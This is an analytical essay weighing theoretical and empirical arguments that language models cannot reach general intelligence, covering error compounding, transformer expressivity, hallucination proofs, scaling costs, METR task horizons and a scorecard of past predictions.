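The algebra in the error-compounding argument is right, but it assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*). LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*).

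The assumption about recovery makes the most difference. Suppose a model still slips once per 1,000 tokens, but after a slip each further token has a 5% chance of putting it back on course, perhaps because it rereads a line and corrects the mistake. In the long run, it is off course for 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.05), or about 2%, of the time. It would therefore finish a 10,000-token answer on course about 98% of the time, compared with 0.005% if it could never recover. Miranda proposes to test which formula better fits real systems whose work is checked by a program, but reports no results. An early reply to LeCun, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, had already pointed out that a model can write down a wrong answer and then revise it, so the chance of error can fall as well as rise.

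LeCun could reply that e counts only the mistakes that make a correct answer impossible. That makes the formula easier to defend, but we can no longer estimate e by counting the mistakes in a model's output, because most of them may be harmless. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a finding that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. They argue that long answers depend on a limited number of key decisions. If only 100 of the 10,000 tokens mattered, and the model got each of those right 99.9% of the time, the answer would be correct about 90% of the time. They admit that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on a single test.

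Even if we grant every assumption, the formula doesn't set a maximum length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned it round to find how many steps a model can take before its chance of success drops to one half:

steps = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − e)

If each step has an independent chance e of being wrong, the chance of making no errors falls to about half after 69 steps when e is 1%, 693 steps when it is 0.1%, and 6,931 steps when it is 0.01%. To prove a limit, LeCun would have to show that e can't fall below some value, and he gives no reason to think it can't.

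In one respect, ordinary language models do worse than his formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B almost never got the first turn wrong, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, models made more new mistakes, and larger models were no less affected. *LongProc* (2025) reports that accuracy on long outputs usually fell faster than it would at a constant error rate.

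Reasoning models seem to have overcome this problem. Sinha and colleagues found that, in these models, earlier mistakes did not make new ones more likely. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't carry out four steps in a single turn. Its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

LeCun's slide also cites a 2023 study by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, which *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) re-examines. In that study, accuracy fell from 59% on three-digit multiplication to 4% on four-digit multiplication. Long multiplication takes 9 single-digit products for two three-digit numbers and 16 for two four-digit numbers. If errors in these products were the only problem, accuracy should have fallen only to about 39%. The model evidently had some other difficulty with the longer multiplications, such as an unreliable method.

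### What do METR's task lengths show?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. In May 2026 METR published an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

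Suppose that a task of this length takes the model 500,000 tokens, including its reasoning. On LeCun's formula, a 50% success rate would require no more than one error per 720,000 tokens. Coding assistants make mistakes far more often than that, so they must be recovering from most of them, for example by reading the error message when their code fails a test and trying again.

METR's results for GPT-5 also count against a constant error rate. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result all six times, but about two thirds did. Some tasks may need many more tokens than others that take a person just as long, which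 would explain part of the difference. But failure seems to have depended more on the task than on chance errors during a run.

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can score, so a model often gets quick feedback when it makes a mistake. A model drafting a business plan may get no such feedback, so its errors could build up much as LeCun feared. METR says models do worse on messier tasks.

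A more formal version of LeCun's argument, *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), proves under idealised assumptions that performance decays exponentially in one long, unbroken run. It also finds that splitting the work into segments with resets limits the decay. A system around the model can provide those resets, as the checks did in the system that solved a million-step Tower of Hanoi. People need similar help, since a writer who could never reread or cross out a line would rarely produce a flawless chapter.

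### How much can a model compute before it answers?

In his lecture, LeCun also objects that language models perform a "constant number of computational steps between input and output". A theorem supports this objection.

Suppose five cups in a row each hide a different coin, and the task is to work out where every coin ends up after a written list of swaps, such as "2 and 5, then 1 and 4". A transformer that answers immediately passes the list through a fixed number of layers, however many swaps it contains. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) proved that a single pass, with numbers of limited precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve. Most computer scientists believe that the cup problem, with lists of any length, is outside this class, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer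 can answer every such list in one pass.

The difficulty disappears if the model writes down the new order after each swap, because it then only has to apply one swap to the last order it wrote. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a slightly adapted design, and enough written steps for the length of the input, can solve any step-by-step problem like this one that needs only a fixed amount of memory. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

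The first theorem clearly defines the systems it covers and the ability they lack, but it assumes that the model answers in a single pass, which no reasoning model does. The second theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and it assumes that the model has room for all its steps. A person would also fail at the original task, because nobody can glance at 100 swaps and name the final order.

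### Are false answers inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli claimed to prove that no language model can avoid false output. They count any answer that differs from the correct one as a hallucination. The heart of the proof is a method for choosing the correct answers so that every model on a list gets some of them wrong:

1. Number the models 1, 2, 3 and so on, and number all possible questions in the same way.
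2. For question 1, choose a correct answer that differs from the one model 1 gives.
3. For question 2, choose one that neither model 1 nor model 2 gives. For question 3, avoid the answers of models 1 to 3, and continue in the same way.
4. Each model now gets every question wrong from its own number onwards, although another program could calculate all the correct answers.

This proof still applies whatever engineers add to a model. A model with more training, a database and a calculator is still a program, so we can put it on a new list and choose new answers to contradict it. But the proof only rules out a model that is never wrong, even when the correct answers have been chosen to contradict it. We have no reason to think that the correct answers in medicine or history are chosen that way. The proof also doesn't establish how often a model must be wrong on ordinary questions, and the rate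 could be one in a billion. If a computer could simulate a human brain, the proof applies to people too.

Adam Kalai and colleagues gave a more practical account in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Suppose a training text gives the birthdays of many little-known people, and 20% of these birthdays appear only once. The number of facts that appear only once is a good guide to how many similar facts the text leaves out. Because birthdays are arbitrary, a model cannot infer the missing ones from the others. A base model that always answers, and whose confidence matches its training data, should therefore get at least about 20% of such birthdays wrong.

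Kalai and colleagues don't consider this a permanent limit, because a system could look up answers in a database and say "I don't know" when it finds none. They think many models guess instead because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank. They propose that tests state a required level of confidence and penalise mistakes accordingly. If the required level is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

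People can't guess a stranger's birthday either, but they usually know not to try. The result therefore shows a real difference between people and base models, but better training and scoring could reduce it.

### Is learning to behave like a person intractable?

The most ambitious argument is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), where van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to have formally proved that building systems with human-like cognition is intractable. Intractable means that the computation needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it.

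They imagine a learner that receives examples, each of which pairs a situation with what a person did in it. The learner must find a program, below some set length, that chooses a suitable response at least slightly more often than chance would. They call this problem AI-by-Learning, and argue as follows:

1. Suppose that some efficient method could solve AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it examples from a different problem, in which either a short program predicts every answer perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which is the case.
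3. If a perfect program exists, the method will find one that beats chance. If none exists, the method can't find one.
4. The method would therefore solve the second problem efficiently. That problem is known to be intractable, so no such method exists.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a flaw in the move from step 1 to step 2. The method in step 1 only has to learn from examples of human behaviour, but step 2 gives it examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is much more orderly than such a source has to be. Chess moves follow the rules of chess, and sentences mostly follow a grammar. A method could exploit this order to learn human behaviour and still fail on the examples in step 2.

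Guerzhoy adds that if the proof were sound, it would also show that no machine can efficiently learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection on which neural networks succeeded in 2012. Replacing "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout the proof would not change the mathematics. The proof would also rule out efficiently learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which is a trivial task.

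Van Rooij and colleagues have therefore proved that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. Some things are unlearnable in practice, such as the output of a well-designed code whose key is secret. But the result has an important qualification. It holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models", according to a report in the Dutch online journal Neerlandistiek (2024) on one of van Rooij's talks. Successful learners always have such assumptions built in. For example, a network designed for images treats neighbouring pixels as related.

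To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically, then show that even a learner with well-chosen assumptions can't acquire it. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that repairing it is impossible, and he hasn't proved that machines can learn to behave like people. Children learn to speak and behave like the people around them within a few years. Evolution helps them, but their success shows that a learner with the right starting point can acquire this behaviour.

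None of these results proves that language models can't reach general intelligence. Only Xu's applies to every system engineers could build, and it rules out infallibility, which people don't have either.

### Could money or data run out first?

Something can be possible in principle and still cost too much. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning had been a cheap way to improve language models because companies started out spending almost nothing on it. Suppose it once took up a millionth of a company's training budget. Multiplying that spending by a million would only double the budget, but multiplying it by a million again would make the budget about 500,000 times larger. Ord estimated that scaling up reinforcement learning by the same factor as companies already had would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

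Companies have not attempted anything on that scale, and Ord is probably right that they couldn't, but progress did not stall. In November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on Ramez Naam's Substack, reports METR's estimate that the company's own index of model capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Researchers think the use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). The commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR also saw no strong diminishing returns, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

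Naam's essay also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, progress depends on budgets that can't grow this quickly for long, and Ord's concern is only postponed. If better methods explain most of the acceleration, the cost of scaling up an old method matters much less. Outsiders can't yet tell which is true, because Anthropic withheld the most relevant evidence.

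Results on real work are much more modest than METR's task lengths suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of its own research tasks that agents completed without help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. After adjusting generously for faulty instructions and tools, Naam calculates that agents complete 80% of tasks that are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about four hours at the same success rate.

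Part of this gap comes from the way METR measures time. Its human testers are new to each project, whereas a company's researchers know their own code and would finish the same task sooner. The essay mentions an estimate that this familiarity could make up to a tenfold difference, but four hours is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. The rest of the gap suggests that tidy tasks with automatic scoring overstate the models' ability.

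Scarce data is the other practical limit. Bouchard argued that many skills, psychotherapy being the main example, leave too few records for a slow learner to learn from. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested agents on professional tasks in eleven fields, and the best model scored 12%. Every model scored zero in law, and only one scored above zero in finance, according to a Turkish news report, Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*.

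These scores fit Bouchard's argument, but they don't establish that scarce data caused the failures. Safety filters blocked some of the work, and an agent had to find what it needed among thousands of files, which is hard for reasons other than scarce data. The fourteen start-ups that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI companies, so they have an interest in showing that models need more of it. But their existence also shows that companies can pay to create data that the internet lacks. It is still unclear how far this will work for therapy, where privacy is the obstacle.

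### Which predictions have failed?

Critics' arguments have led to predictions definite enough to check. These are the outcomes by late November 2026:

| Date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | No pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals" | GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers the same year |
| 2024 | Long answers will go wrong unless developers make a major redesign | Models that still write one token at a time finish tasks that take people hours |
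| Late 2025 | Even a million times more data and computing might not produce one new and correct idea | A model proved an open conjecture in April 2026 |
| March 2026 | A model able to finish unfamiliar games will still explore far more than people | GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many moves in September 2026 |
| Before 2024 | Pretraining on more text won't by itself solve the first ARC puzzles | Held |
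| Mid-2025 | Models won't soon learn on the job as employees do | Held so far |
| March 2026 | Automation will come first where a program can check the work | Held so far |

Reasoning models have an extra stage of training, but they still produce one token after another, and LeCun's formula was about any model that does this. That weakens a reply he could make, that reasoning models are the major redesign he called for.

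The last prediction in the table has some recent support. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest tests, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage. Progress was still exponential on tasks with automatic checks.

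The failed predictions in this list were that models would lack some ability altogether, or would need a redesign or far more practice to get it. Those that held were about a particular training method, an order of events or the next year or two. Seven cases are too few to prove a rule, but narrower claims are usually less likely to be wrong.

Optimists have been wrong too. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, predicted that by late 2026 agents would complete tasks that take people months. Naam finds that such tasks are more than 100 times as long as the real research tasks agents can do.

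When a prediction fails, the argument behind it has a false premise or is weaker than its author thought. The conclusion could still be true for other reasons. LeCun's formula is a poor guide to current models, but Brown University (2026) reported that in April 2026 he still considered language models essentially a dead end. He also argues that text is the wrong thing to learn from, and the formula's failure doesn't affect that argument.

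Suppose a critic is 60% confident in an argument that language models can't reach general intelligence. If the argument is wrong, the critic still thinks there is a 50% chance that models will fall short for some other reason. The critic's confidence that models will fall short is therefore 60% plus half of the remaining 40%, or 80%. A model then does something that had a 5% chance of happening if the argument was right and a 50% chance if it was wrong. By Bayes' rule, confidence in the argument should fall from 60% to 13%, but confidence that models will fall short should fall only from 80% to 57%. Most of that 57% depends on the other reasons, which the critic now has to identify and support with evidence.
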